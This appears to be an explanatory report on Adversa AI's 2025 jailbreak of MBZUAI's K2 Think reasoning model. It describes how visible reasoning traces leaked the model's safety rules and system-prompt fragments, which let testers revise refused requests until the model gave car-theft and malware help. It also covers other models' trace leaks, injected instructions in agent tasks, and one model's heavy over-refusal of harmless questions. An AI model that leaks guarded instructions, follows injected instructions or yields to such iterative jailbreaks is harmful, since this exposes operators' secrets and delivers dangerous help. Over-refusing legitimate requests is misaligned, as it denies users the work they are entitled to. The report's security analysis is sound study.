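# The K2 Think jailbreak report and the security of visible reasoning traces

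## What is K2 Think, and what could its users see?

K2 Think is a reasoning model, which is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi built it with computing power and advice from the local technology company G42. MBZUAI and G42 launched it on 9 September 2025. Anyone could download the model or use it for free on a website that showed its working as well as its answers. Two days after the launch, the security firm Adversa AI reported that this working revealed the model's safety rules and helped an attacker get past them.

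K2 Think is sometimes confused with Kimi K2, an unrelated model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. MBZUAI began using the name K2 for a family of its own models in 2024. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* describes a successor, built on a different base model, that followed in January 2026.

### How the model learned to show its working

K2 Think has 32 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. *K2-Think*, the technical report by Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025), explains that IFM made the model by further training Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. IFM chose Qwen2.5-32B partly because Alibaba had not tuned it for reasoning, which let IFM test its own training recipe in full. The report gives K2 Think a score of 67.99% on four sets of competition mathematics, compared with 67.20% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS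 120B and 64.43% for DeepSeek V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters.

K2 Think learned to write out its reasoning before answering through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. The team used a public collection of questions with long worked solutions in mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and general chat. The solutions followed a fixed format, with the reasoning first and the answer after it. The model learned to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in these solutions from the text before it. After enough examples, a long stretch of working becomes the most likely continuation of any new question, and the answer can then draw on that working.

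That stretch of working is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. K2 Think's responses averaged about 20,000 tokens on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where every answer is a single whole number, so nearly all of that text must have been working.

The next stage was reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 problems from areas such as mathematics, code and logic, all with answers that a program can check. Cheng and colleagues describe rewarding the model for correct answers, and they mention no training on what a trace should or should not disclose.

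The model generates its trace and its answer as one run of text, with tags marking where the trace ends and the answer begins. Whoever builds the website therefore decides whether to display the trace to users.

On K2 Think's website, users could click on an answer to see the full reasoning trace behind it, Adversa AI co-founder Alex Polyakov said in SecurityWeek's *UAE’s K2 Think AI Jailbroken Through Its Own Transparency Features*. The text was plain and unfiltered, according to *UAE’s new K2 Think AI model jailbroken hours after release* (Çıtak, 2025), whereas other services often summarize or hide their models' reasoning.

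### One question through the full system

"K2 Think" can mean the 32-billion-parameter model or the larger system that IFM built around it. The larger system calls on other language models too. MBZUAI published the code for it as *K2-Think-Inference*, which makes it possible to follow a question from start to finish. Suppose a user asks for the smallest constant that makes a certain inequality true:

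1. An outside language model reads the question and judges whether it is hard, meaning a difficult problem in mathematics, science or programming, or a question that calls for information from the internet. If it is, the outside model lists up to four topics worth looking up. (The code never actually looks them up. They only feed the next step.)
2. The outside model turns the topics into a plan for solving the problem, under orders not to give away or hint at the answer.
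3. The code attaches the plan to the user's question and passes both to K2 Think, which writes a trace and then an answer.
4. All of this happens three times in parallel, which yields three candidates. They differ because the models pick their words with some randomness.
5. The outside model compares two of the answers, keeps the better one and compares it with the remaining one. It normally sees only the answers and not the traces. The code then returns the winning candidate whole, trace included.

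The system skips the plan for everyday questions that the outside model does not rate as hard, so K2 Think receives the user's words unchanged. The system still generates three candidate answers and compares them.

It is unclear how much of this ran on the public website. Cheng and colleagues write that they were deploying their "full reasoning system" for public use, but they do not state whether the website ran every step. The published code does not settle this either, because it leaves the name of the outside model blank and suggests one of Alibaba's larger models as an example. It is also unclear what hardware K2 Think ran on at launch. In its launch statement, MBZUAI (2025) promised that K2 Think would "soon" run on the very fast chips of the American company Cerebras, while the technical report describes it as already running there, at about 2,000 tokens per second.

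These gaps matter to anyone who wants to repeat an experiment on the website. The trace a visitor opened may have been the only one the model wrote, or it may have been chosen over two others. Because of the randomness, the same question could also produce a different trace the next time.

The difference between model and system also matters to anyone who downloads the weights. The model card, the documentation IFM publishes with the weights, lists a score of 90.83% on the 2024 examination, but the full system achieved that score, using plans and three candidates. The trained model by itself scored 86.26%.

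### System prompts, safeguards and jailbreaks

A chatbot's operator usually places text, called the system prompt, before the user's message. It might give the assistant a name, set its tone or list subjects to avoid, and users do not normally see it. K2 Think's weights come with a default system prompt in MBZUAI's *K2-Think / chat_template.jinja*, a small file that assembles the model's input. The default prompt gives the model's name and maker and instructs the model to reason first and then answer, in separate tags. Anyone who runs the model can replace this prompt. The published code for the full system contains the same default.

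Neither file contains a safety rule. If the website's model was following written rules, the operator must have added them. A model can also refuse a request because of its training, without any written rule.

The term "safeguards" covers training that makes a model likely to refuse dangerous requests, instructions in the system prompt, and filters that check inputs or outputs. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. IFM's model card mentions "various techniques" for reducing harmful output without naming them, but it does give summary scores from safety tests that MBZUAI ran before the launch.

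For example, a town library might put a reasoning model on its website to answer readers' questions. The library's system prompt includes an instruction not to discuss other readers' loans. A reader waiting for a novel asks who has it. The assistant declines to name the borrower and offers to put the reader on the waiting list.

That refusal is correct, because it keeps the borrower's name private and still gives the reader some help. Suppose the website also displays the trace, which reads roughly, "The reader wants to know who has the book. My instructions forbid any discussion of other readers' loans, so I should decline and offer the waiting list." Anyone who opens the trace learns that the library has such a rule, roughly how it is worded, and that it was the reason for the refusal. Without the trace, the reader couldn't tell whether the assistant was following a rule or had no access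 to the loan records.

In this example, a jailbreak would be a message that got the assistant to name the borrower anyway. If an attempt fails, a user who can read the trace can see what blocked it instead of having to guess from a polite refusal. A filter that checks only final answers would not help the library, because there is nothing wrong with the answer.

It is not surprising that a trace repeats instructions. K2 Think receives the system prompt and the user's message as one continuous text, with markers between the parts, and a rule that bears on the question is relevant to the reply. Good solutions to mathematics problems also often begin by restating the conditions. A model trained on thousands of these solutions may well do the same with requests it should refuse, although Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

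Security researchers use the term prompt extraction for getting a model to reveal its system prompt, usually in its answers. If the reasoning trace is visible, part of the prompt can also appear there when a user asks about something else, even if the model would decline a direct request for it.

### What was open, and what the operator could still change

At the launch, MBZUAI called K2 Think "fully open source", from the training data and weights to the software for running it. Its website also showed users the model's reasoning traces. MBZUAI could hide those traces later much more easily than it could withdraw data, weights and software it had already released.

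MBZUAI has the least power over the weights and the code. IFM put the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and anyone who downloads them can run K2 Think on their own machines without contacting MBZUAI. These users choose the system prompt and see every trace, since the trace is part of the model's output. The terms of use forbid illegal and harmful uses and make users solely responsible for what they do with the model, but MBZUAI cannot monitor use on other people's computers. It can publish a corrected version, but it cannot correct or recall the copies people already have.

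This is true of open-weight models in general. *Security Stress Test*, an examination of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro by the safety organisation FAR.AI, points out that developers cannot patch such a model once they have released it, so a jailbreak that works on a released copy keeps working. A 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that users can probably remove the safeguards from any open-weight model altogether, which would make a release potentially irreversible.

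The training data was less open than the launch statement suggests. Cheng and colleagues used public datasets for the training they did themselves, so others can inspect the worked solutions and the checkable problems. The release did not include the far larger body of text that Alibaba used to train Qwen2.5-32B. MBZUAI (2026) effectively conceded that the 2025 model was not fully open when it described K2 Think V2 as the first version to be open "from end-to-end", starting with the data for its initial training. MBZUAI could remove a bad example from the datasets after the release, but this would affect only newly trained models, because K2 Think's weights would still carry whatever it had learned from that example.

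The traces on the website come from the hosted service, which is the model as its operator runs it for the public. The operator controls this service. It can hide the traces, shorten them or filter out any mention of the rules. It can also rewrite the system prompt, add a filter or replace the model, and everyone who uses the website gets the change at once. The only traces it can't change or remove are those that users have already copied.

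A company can show its model's reasoning traces while keeping the weights secret, or publish the weights while showing only answers on its website. MBZUAI published the weights and showed the traces, which makes it easy to confuse the two when discussing what went wrong. Hiding the traces on the website would keep visitors from seeing the rules the operator wrote for it. This would change nothing for people with their own copy of the model, who have little reason to look for those rules because the downloaded copy doesn't include them.

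Cheng and colleagues said they ran a public service partly because it could change. Alongside the fixed files, they wanted a "living system" that outsiders could stress-test and the team could keep improving publicly.

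## What did Adversa AI report, and how strong is its evidence?

Adversa AI published the first widely reported stress test of K2 Think on 11 September 2025, two days after the launch. Its blog post, *AI Reasoning Leakage Vulnerability*, reported that the model's traces of refused requests revealed safety rules, and that this information helped later requests succeed.

Adversa's Alex Polyakov called the weakness "partial prompt leaking", meaning that pieces of the system prompt appear in the trace. The post's title calls the attack "self-betrayal", which is the wider process in which an attacker uses those pieces to get past the safeguards. The distinction matters because a model can leak its rules without anyone getting past them, and people often jailbreak models without seeing any rules. Adversa's evidence for the leak is much stronger than its evidence that the leak caused the jailbreak.

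Adversa AI, which sells red-teaming, used its automated testing platform to send K2 Think a jailbreak attempt. The model refused, but the platform flagged the response because the reasoning trace seemed to contain fragments of the model's instructions. Adversa used these fragments to revise the request, and K2 Think eventually explained how to steal a car. A second test, on creating malware, also succeeded. The post shows screenshots of both.

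### Why feedback helps an attacker

Adversa describes its method as an oracle attack, which learns from how a system responds to failed attempts. This can work very well, just as a combination lock is much easier to open if each wrong guess reveals which digits are correct.

Suppose a lock has three dials, each numbered 0 to 9. If the lock does nothing except open or stay shut, a thief may have to try all 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief can solve the dials one at a time, in at most 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 tries. The advantage grows with the number of dials. For a six-dial lock, the clicks reduce the maximum from a million tries to 60.

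A trace that mentions a particular rule gives an attacker something specific to work on, while a bare refusal shows only that the attempt failed.

The comparison fails in two ways, though. Setting one dial on a lock doesn't affect the others, but a model responds to a request as a whole, so wording that gets around one rule may run into another or make the request look more suspicious. A lock also has only one right combination, whereas many different wordings might get the same help out of a model, so an attacker may succeed without learning most of the rules.

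K2 Think does not always respond the same way, so it may refuse a request and then answer the identical request a minute later. Adversa AI lists "deterministic responses" among the reasons the flaw is severe, arguing that the same rules trigger consistently, but its post reports no test that repeated the same request. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a revised request succeeded because of the revision or by chance.

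The lock example explains why feedback could help an attacker, but its drop from 1,000 tries to 30 doesn't indicate the size of any effect on K2 Think, which would have to be measured.

### Did the traces reveal real rules?

It is quite plausible that K2 Think's reasoning traces revealed parts of its instructions. In the car-theft example, the model refused twice, and each time Adversa found a new piece of its apparent instructions in the trace. This fits MBZUAI's own result from before the launch, which gave the model a safe score of only 0.35 out of 1 for resisting prompt extraction.

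Other models have leaked in the same way. In *Exploiting DeepSeek R1* (March 2025), the security company Trend Micro describes a test in which the system prompt contained a secret and an instruction not to disclose it. DeepSeek-R1 kept the secret out of its answer but wrote it in its trace, although the user had not asked for it, because the model went through everything it had been given that might help with the question. MBZUAI later saw something similar when it tested one of its own models, which it had told to guard a password unless the user supplied the correct one. According to the model's technical report, *K2-V2* (2025), the model sometimes wrote the real password in its trace while checking a user's guess, even when its final answer did not reveal it. The team saw similar problems in several proprietary models.

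In both of these tests the researchers knew the secret, so they could recognise a leak. Adversa AI does not compare the text in K2 Think's traces with the website's actual system prompt. The default prompt contains no safety rules, so either MBZUAI had added some for the website, or K2 Think was describing rules that it had picked up in training or made up. Only the first would strictly be a prompt leak, though an attacker might not care which it was as long as the information helped.

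Without the prompt, readers also can't check the post's claim that an attacker "progressively maps the entire defensive structure", because the two disclosures might cover most of the rules or only a small part of them.

### Did the leak cause the jailbreak?

The post gives figures on this, but they are weak evidence. It describes five attempts, of which the first four fail but reveal 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the model's defences, and the fifth has "100% success". Adversa does not explain how it measured these percentages. It would have needed a complete list of the defences to know that one attempt had revealed 20% of them, and a 100% success rate means little for a single attempt. The sequence is best read as an illustration of the idea.

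It doesn't match Adversa's own example either. According to the post's summary, K2 Think went from invulnerable to completely compromised "in just 5-6 tries", yet the car-theft request succeeded on the third prompt. In the five-step sequence, the third attempt fails. Adversa may have left some attempts out of the example, or the summary may refer to other tests. In the post, Adversa does not explain the difference or give the number of tries for the malware test.

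Adversa's post reports no sample size or repeated trials. It also has no comparison with hidden traces, so there is no way to know how its testers would have done without seeing them. A fair test would give two groups of attackers the same number of attempts at each of a few dozen harmful requests. One group would see K2 Think's traces and the other only its answers. If the first group succeeded much more often, the traces would be the likely reason.

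They might have done quite well. In Adversa AI's *AI Red Teaming Reasoning LLM US vs China* (2025), published seven months earlier, the company asked seven models how to hot-wire a car, using a jailbreak it had made public almost two years before. The jailbreak did not depend on reading traces, and it worked on four models: DeepSeek R1, Google's Gemini Flash 2 Thinking, Moonshot's Kimi 1.5 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max. It might have failed on K2 Think, and Adversa does not report trying it, but reasoning models were clearly not well protected against requests about car theft in 2025.

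Tests on other models also suggest that an attacker may not need the traces. In *AutoRAN*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built an automated attack that can use a model's visible reasoning to revise failed requests.

Nearly every attack on OpenAI's o3 worked on the first request, before the attacker had seen any of o3's reasoning. Attacks on OpenAI's o4-mini often took more tries. In two sets of 50 harmful requests, 38 succeeded on the first try in one set and 31 in the other. The rest all succeeded within ten tries, so feedback of any kind could have made the difference for at most 12 requests in the first set and 19 in the second.

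These results show that a successful jailbreak of a model with visible traces is weak evidence that the traces made it possible. They don't refute Adversa, because the attack that Liang and colleagues built was already so strong that visible traces could often add little. Someone who starts with a crude request, as Adversa did, might gain far more from seeing why it failed.

Trend Micro ran into the same difficulty with DeepSeek-R1. Its article opens by saying that attackers can exploit visible reasoning to "significantly increase attack success rates", but later says only that the company suspects a link and that confirming it will take more research. Its automated tests compared different kinds of attack, all with the reasoning visible. Attempts to steal sensitive data succeeded more often than jailbreaks. This could be because traces are better at leaking secrets than at helping people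 get around refusals, or because R1 was worse at guarding data.

Adversa's post also does not establish how much harm the answers could have done. In it, Adversa describes the malware answer as having "quite extensive coverage" but does not assess whether the instructions were correct or went beyond what a web search would find. Still, K2 Think apparently gave help it had first refused, which is enough to call the result a jailbreak.

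### Has anyone repeated it?

No one appears to have published an independent replication on K2 Think. The closest is *Closing the Loop* (Ali and Ewais, 2025), from WitnessAI, a company that sells a filter for blocking jailbreaks. Ali and Ewais write that the same attack also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI's system blocked the final answer, but they captured reasoning steps with detailed instructions for hot-wiring a car. They don't say how many trials they ran or describe any test of K2 Think.

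The article also leaves unclear whether Ali and Ewais read GPT-5's reasoning and adapted their requests to it, or simply reused Adversa's prompts. It lists the three prompts from Adversa's car-theft example, but as a demonstration that WitnessAI's filter catches them. If Ali and Ewais reused those prompts, their result would count somewhat against Adversa's explanation. Adversa had fitted the prompts to the rules it found in K2 Think's traces, so if the same prompts also worked on a model with different instructions, the leaked rules may not have mattered much.

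Adversa, Trend Micro and WitnessAI all sell protection against the kind of problem they describe. This is normal in computer security, where vendors find many real flaws, and it is no reason to think that Adversa faked its screenshots. But the post credits Adversa's own platform with the discovery and ends by inviting readers to try it, which gives the company a commercial incentive to present two successful jailbreaks of a new model as a "devastating new attack". Claims in the post that go beyond the screenshots therefore call for more caution.

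### What the press added

Press reports disagree about how soon after release K2 Think was jailbroken. Çıtak wrote in Dataconomy that Polyakov discovered the flaw "hours after its release", and repeated this timing in a second article on the same day, *MBZUAI’s K2 Think AI model jailbroken after public release* (2025). Nelson's Dark Reading article has the same timing in its headline, *‘K2 Think’ AI Model Jailbroken Mere Hours After Release*. But Business of Tech (2025) put the jailbreak "just two days after its public launch".

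Both could be right, since Polyakov may have found the flaw on 9 September and published it on the 11th. Adversa's post gives only the later date, not the date of the testing. Two days is therefore the safer figure for publication, and the claim that the discovery took "hours" is unconfirmed.

The coverage is also vague about how many attempts the jailbreak took. Çıtak wrote of "multiple attempts" in one article and "a few tries" in the other. In SecurityWeek's general description of the method, the third prompt will probably fail, but in Adversa's example it was the one that worked.

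Adversa showed results on only two subjects, but some of the reported claims were broader. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker who knew all the guardrails could get "anything desired", and Çıtak reported Polyakov's view that enough effort could open up any restricted topic. These claims may be true, but two examples cannot establish them. SecurityWeek, Business of Tech and both of Çıtak's articles rely on Adversa's account and mention no tests of their own, so together they count as one piece of evidence.

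### Was K2 Think unusual?

Polyakov told SecurityWeek that mainstream chatbots "like ChatGPT or DeepSeek" do not show users their full step-by-step reasoning or spell out their safety logic.

He was right about ChatGPT. After OpenAI changed how o3-mini displayed its reasoning in early 2025, users saw a tidied-up version, and OpenAI said that the raw chain of thought "remains hidden", as TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1* reported.

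He seems to have been wrong about DeepSeek. In January 2025, Platformer's *DeepSeek is also a design story* described how the company's chatbot showed its chain of thought to ordinary users, and argued that this partly explained its success. DeepSeek's documentation states that its API gives developers access to the chain of thought so that users can "view, display, and distill it". The traces also exposed safety logic. Trend Micro found that R1's traces revealed exceptions to its refusals, and its testers used those exceptions to get past the refusals. This was much the same idea as Adversa's, six months before Adversa's post.

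This makes K2 Think less of a special case than Polyakov suggested. It also makes the weakness more important, because a far more popular service had been showing its reasoning for months.

Adversa was more cautious with SecurityWeek than in its own post about how widely its finding applied. SecurityWeek reported that the company did not suggest the attack would necessarily work on other models. In the post, Adversa warns that major technology companies' systems "could be vulnerable right now", and it extends the warning to medical, financial and educational software that explains its decisions. The two statements are compatible, since a system can be at risk without the attack being certain to work on it, but the post is far more alarming. The interview is closer to the evidence, because the post reports results only for K2 Think.

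## What did MBZUAI know before launch, and what did it do afterwards?

MBZUAI knew before the launch that K2 Think protected its system prompt poorly and that some kinds of jailbreak worked on it more than half the time. It published both results in the model's technical report. It does not appear to have replied publicly to Adversa AI. Its later models did better on some safety tests, but MBZUAI does not seem to have published any test of the attack Adversa described, in which an attacker uses the reasoning trace from a refused request to write the next request.

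### The launch tests

Cheng and colleagues tested K2 Think on 100 cases from each of 23 publicly available safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts. They gave the model a safe score between 0 and 1 on each benchmark, then averaged the scores within four groups of benchmarks.

| What the group tested | Benchmarks | Average safe score | Lowest score in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
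| Refusing high-risk content | 7 | 0.83 | 0.49 (physical safety) |
| Staying safe in conversations | 3 | 0.89 | 0.73 (manipulative dialogues) |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | 3 | 0.56 | 0.35 (prompt extraction) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 10 | 0.72 | 0.37 (latent jailbreaks) |
| Overall | 23 | 0.75 | |

K2 Think was good at refusing openly harmful requests, scoring at least 0.95 on four of the seven benchmarks in the first group. It did much worse against some disguised requests, scoring 0.37 on latent jailbreaks, which hide a harmful instruction inside an ordinary task, and 0.43 on role-play attacks, which ask the model to act as a character without rules.

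Its lowest score of all was the 0.35 for prompt extraction. Roughly speaking, it protected its instructions in 35 cases out of 100.

The score of 0.35 is partly luck because it comes from only 100 cases. If each case is a random draw that the model either passes or fails, the standard error is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 100), or about 0.048. Two standard errors either way gives a range of about 0.25 to 0.45, which probably contains the model's true score on this kind of test. That range is too wide to tell whether K2 Think was worse at resisting prompt extraction than latent jailbreaks, but even a score of 0.45 would mean that it failed more than half the time.

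The overall score of 0.75 makes this weakness easy to miss. Prompt extraction was one of three benchmarks in its group, and the group was one of four, so it counted for only a twelfth of the total. The overall score would have been 0.72 if K2 Think had revealed its prompt every time, and 0.80 if it had never revealed it.

K2 Think also did poorly at refusing to help with cyberattacks. It scored 0.47, failing about half of those cases without anyone having studied its traces, so it might have helped Adversa with malware even if Adversa hadn't used the traces.

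### What the benchmarks could not measure

These benchmarks use fixed prompts. The prompts are the same whatever the model replies, whereas Adversa read each refusal and changed its request.

The conversation tests came closest to this because they run over several turns, and Cheng and colleagues describe K2 Think as especially robust to repeated attempts. But the three datasets date from 2019 to 2023, so the people who wrote the dialogues were not reacting to K2 Think's traces.

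A benchmark score also reveals little about how a model handles repeated attempts. K2 Think scored 0.84 on a jailbreak test that rewrites harmful requests in a different grammatical tense. If each attempt had an independent 16% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. But if the model always failed on the same 16 requests and always refused the other 84, repeating a refused request would achieve nothing. The score can't distinguish between these possibilities because it comes from 100 different cases. An attacker who learned from each refusal might do better than either calculation suggests.

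The prompt extraction test was also limited to attempts to make the model reveal its instructions, whereas Adversa asked about stealing a car and found what appeared to be instructions in the trace. Cheng and colleagues do not state whether they graded traces as well as answers.

The 0.35 was therefore evidence of a closely related weakness. It was a good reason to check the traces before making them public, but it did not show that reading them would help anyone jailbreak the model.

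### What MBZUAI said it would improve

Cheng and colleagues were open about the poor results. They wrote that they were already working on how the public service handled physical and cyber risks, and that its resistance to jailbreaks needed thorough improvement. They also saw room to improve the model's resistance to prompt extraction. They gave no dates for this work and did not mention hiding or filtering the traces.

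They also named no minimum score that K2 Think had to reach before release. The omission matters more for an open-weight model than for a website, because MBZUAI could not take back the weights after releasing them.

G42 also had some part in the safety work. Cheng and colleagues thank the company for its expertise in evaluation methods and "safety protocols" but do not describe what it contributed.

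MBZUAI had also invited outsiders to stress-test the service, and the team hoped to learn how best to "battle-test" language models that the public can use. Adversa's report, the kind of scrutiny the team had asked for, arrived within two days.

### No known public reply

MBZUAI, IFM and G42 appear not to have replied publicly to Adversa. Neither SecurityWeek nor Çıtak's first article quotes anyone from these organisations or mentions asking them for comment. The Hugging Face page where Cheng and colleagues released the weights had eight open discussions in July 2026, and none of their titles referred to Adversa or a jailbreak.

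MBZUAI may have responded to the report without announcing it, by rewriting the website's system prompt, filtering the traces or answering Adversa privately. Only repeating the test on the website could show whether the weakness remained.

### Testing the traces themselves

Three months after the launch, IFM published a test of reasoning traces on a different model, K2-V2. IFM trained this 70-billion-parameter model from scratch and released it in December 2025.

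*K2-V2* judged the safety of the model's traces and answers separately and compared how often each was harmful, to find out where the model's safeguards take effect. If the safeguards shape the model's reasoning from the start, the trace should be about as safe as the answer. A harmful trace followed by a safe answer means the safeguards are working more like a filter at the end, and a user who can see the trace can read the harmful content left out of the answer.

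The size of the gap varied between datasets. In some cases the answer was fine but the trace contained something it should not have, such as the password that K2-V2 was supposed to guard. The team left this problem for future work.

This is the most relevant test that MBZUAI has published, but it would probably have missed much of what Adversa reported. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to steal a car and its trace mentions the rule behind the refusal. The trace doesn't explain how to steal a car, so a judge looking for harmful content would pass it. To catch the leak, the judge would have to check the trace for the model's own instructions. Finding out whether the leak mattered would take a second experiment, in which attackers used the leaked rule.

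The team also changed its approach to prompt extraction. In September, Cheng and colleagues treated K2 Think's poor score as something to improve. In December, the team wrote that it had not trained K2-V2 to resist prompt extraction, because "we do not conceal system prompts" when deploying a fully open model. It accepted that this made K2-V2 less suitable for operators who need to protect their instructions, and planned to offer stronger protection as an option.

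This discussion is the clearest public statement of how MBZUAI thinks about such leaks, though the team does not mention Adversa in it. The argument makes sense if a system prompt contains nothing worth hiding, but it does not address Adversa's concern that knowing the rules makes them easier to get around.

### Was K2-V2 safer than K2 Think?

The same report has the only direct comparison between K2 Think and a later model, K2-V2. IFM tested both on 58 safety datasets under the same conditions, and K2-V2 did better in every category.

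This is good evidence that K2-V2 was safer on those tests, but not that IFM had repaired a particular fault in K2 Think. K2-V2 has more than twice as many parameters, and IFM trained it from scratch on different data.

Some of the improvement may also have come from refusing too much. In IFM's full evaluation, K2-V2 gave the desired response to 12,702 of 14,700 prompts, or 86.41%, across 72 datasets. Most of the datasets reward refusals, but a few contain harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python program. K2-V2 scored 0.11 on one of these, OR-Bench, and a model that refuses so many harmless questions will look strong on tests that reward refusals.

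More than half of the datasets on which K2-V2 scored below 0.8 were jailbreak tests, even though IFM had trained the model on examples meant to help it resist jailbreaks.

### The scores for K2 Think V2

K2 Think V2 followed in January 2026. IFM made it by training K2-V2 further in reasoning. On the model card, MBZUAI reports safety rates of 98.20% for content and public safety, 97.98% for truthfulness and reliability, 97.25% for bias and other social harms, and 83.00% for data and infrastructure. It labels the data and infrastructure risk "critical".

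These four figures average about 94%, compared with K2 Think's overall score of 0.75. The difference can't show how much safer the model had become, because the tests were different. MBZUAI uses the name "Safety-4" for both sets of results, but the groups changed. In 2025 one of the four was jailbreak resistance, which has no group of its own in 2026. The 2025 data protection group included prompt extraction and cyberattacks, while MBZUAI describes the 2026 data group as covering privacy, personal information and physical safety.

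In the announcement, MBZUAI makes one claim of progress on cyberattacks. It says K2 Think V2 refused 89.5% of requests to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. It calls this an improvement of "over 66%" on previous releases but doesn't give the earlier figure. If the 66% means percentage points, the earlier refusal rate was about 23%. If it means a relative increase, the rate was about 54%. Neither matches the 47% that K2 Think scored on cyberattack assistance before launch, so MBZUAI probably used a different test or model as its baseline.

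The announcement and the model card give no results for prompt extraction or the safety of traces, and neither mentions Adversa. MBZUAI reports that the model keeps following safety instructions in its system prompt through very long inputs, but a model can follow an instruction and still repeat it in its trace.

### What IFM tested in 2026

IFM's largest safety evaluation so far came in November 2026 with K2-Horizon, a family of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. *K2-Horizon* (2026) tested each model on 16,458 prompts from 88 sets of chat tests, including attempts at prompt extraction. It also tested K2-V2 on all but one of these sets with the same judge, so the two generations can be compared.

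| Safe score (higher is better) | K2-V2 | K2-Horizon, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.967 | 0.918 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 0.911 | 0.828 |
| Answering harmless requests | 0.637 | 0.800 |

The two models' overall scores are identical, but K2-Horizon was more helpful with harmless requests and easier to attack. IFM warns against calling either model "safer" based on these numbers.

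K2-V2's score rose from 86.41% in December 2025 to 90.1% in November 2026 because IFM had changed the tests and how it scored them, so results from different years are hard to compare. This includes the results for cyberattack assistance, where K2 Think scored 0.47 in 2025 and K2-Horizon scored 0.760. Both results come from the same source benchmark, but IFM did not include K2 Think in the 2026 evaluation or name the judge it used in 2025. The improvement may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

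K2-Horizon was still weak at protecting its instructions. It scored 0.705 on prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts text that the model treats as instructions, and 0.735 on a test based on Gandalf, a game in which players try to get a model to reveal a secret. All six models had similar weaknesses. IFM therefore attributes them to its training methods and expects that better methods could help the whole family.

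In the chat evaluation, the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, graded only final answers, so a model could write its system prompt into its trace and still pass. The team used each prompt once, with no attacker adapting, and acknowledges that the scores are therefore probably optimistic. The 2025 K2 Think tests had the same limit, but Cheng and colleagues did not state it explicitly.

IFM also tested K2-Horizon as an agent that could use a browser, run code and change files. In 40 of the tasks the user's request was innocent, but a web page, file or tool result contained harmful instructions. The largest model fully refused only one of these tasks, and in 25 it made real progress towards the harmful goal. IFM recommends that a person approve any important action the model takes.

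The team's explanation is that K2-Horizon often recognises danger by the words in a request rather than by what the requested action would do. If K2 Think did the same, a trace that revealed which words had led to a refusal would have helped an attacker. IFM has not reported testing this on either model.

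## Should users see a model's reasoning?

Users can get much of the benefit of a visible trace from a good summary, and a company can hide the full trace from the public while still showing it to the people who oversee the model. Polyakov, however, told SecurityWeek that "explainability and security may be fundamentally incompatible", and that a company must therefore choose between an AI that is transparent but hackable and one that is secure but untrustworthy.

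He compared an attacker who reads traces to a negotiator who can read the other side's mind. The comparison is fair for an attack, where any hint about why the model refused is useful. It fits ordinary use less well, because most users just want a correct answer and nothing needs to be hidden from them.

### The case for visible traces

Users can check a trace for mistakes. If K2 Think gets a mathematics problem wrong, the trace may contain the line where it dropped a minus sign, and a user who finds that line can correct the solution. But K2 Think's traces on competition problems average 20,000 tokens, which is very roughly 15,000 words, or an hour's reading, so most people will skim them at best.

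Outside researchers probably gain more from visible traces. If MBZUAI had hidden them, K2 Think might still have answered Adversa's final request, but outsiders would not have seen the reasoning behind its two refusals. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) could judge DeepSeek-R1's traces separately from its answers because they could see both. They judged only the answers of OpenAI's o3-mini, and they list the secrecy around such models' safeguards as a limit of their study.

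Another argument comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows exactly how it works. Only the key, a short secret that its users can easily change, should need protecting. Engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to security in general, and "security through obscurity" is their usual criticism of a system that is safe only while nobody understands it. Adversa AI's post instead described security through obscurity as something AI systems need.

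By Kerckhoffs's standard, the safeguards are at fault if a model gives dangerous help to anyone who knows its rules. The rules are often easy to guess anyway. In the CTC Sentinel article's test of 27 models, each harmful request was tried once, with no feedback. Changing only the stated reason for a request raised the rate at which models helped from 17% to 42%.

Kerckhoffs's principle is harder to apply to language models than to ciphers because nobody seems to have built a language model that resists attack without any secrecy. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found some way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time its testers needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. As long as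 safeguards can be beaten, a secret that delays an attacker by another hour has some value. Kerckhoffs's warning against relying on secrecy doesn't imply that everyone should publish their rules.

### Three audiences

A developer's own monitors and outside auditors read reasoning traces too, and a company can decide separately what they and the public see. Polyakov frames the choice as if "transparent" meant "visible to the public".

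OpenAI kept o3-mini's raw reasoning from users in 2025, yet it relies on traces to oversee its own AI agents, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It has also let an outside auditor, Bronson Schoen of the safety organisation Apollo Research, read its traces, a rare form of access described in Techno 之王's *人类，越来越难理解AI* (2026). DeepSeek, by contrast, gives the chain of thought to any developer who uses its API.

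The European Union's voluntary safety code for advanced models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), takes a similar approach to OpenAI's. It lists monitoring "hidden chains-of-thought" as one way developers can watch for risks after release. Companies that sign the code agree to give independent evaluators free access to the traces of their most capable models, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe. They also send the system prompt to the EU's AI Office, but they could do all of this without showing any traces to the public.

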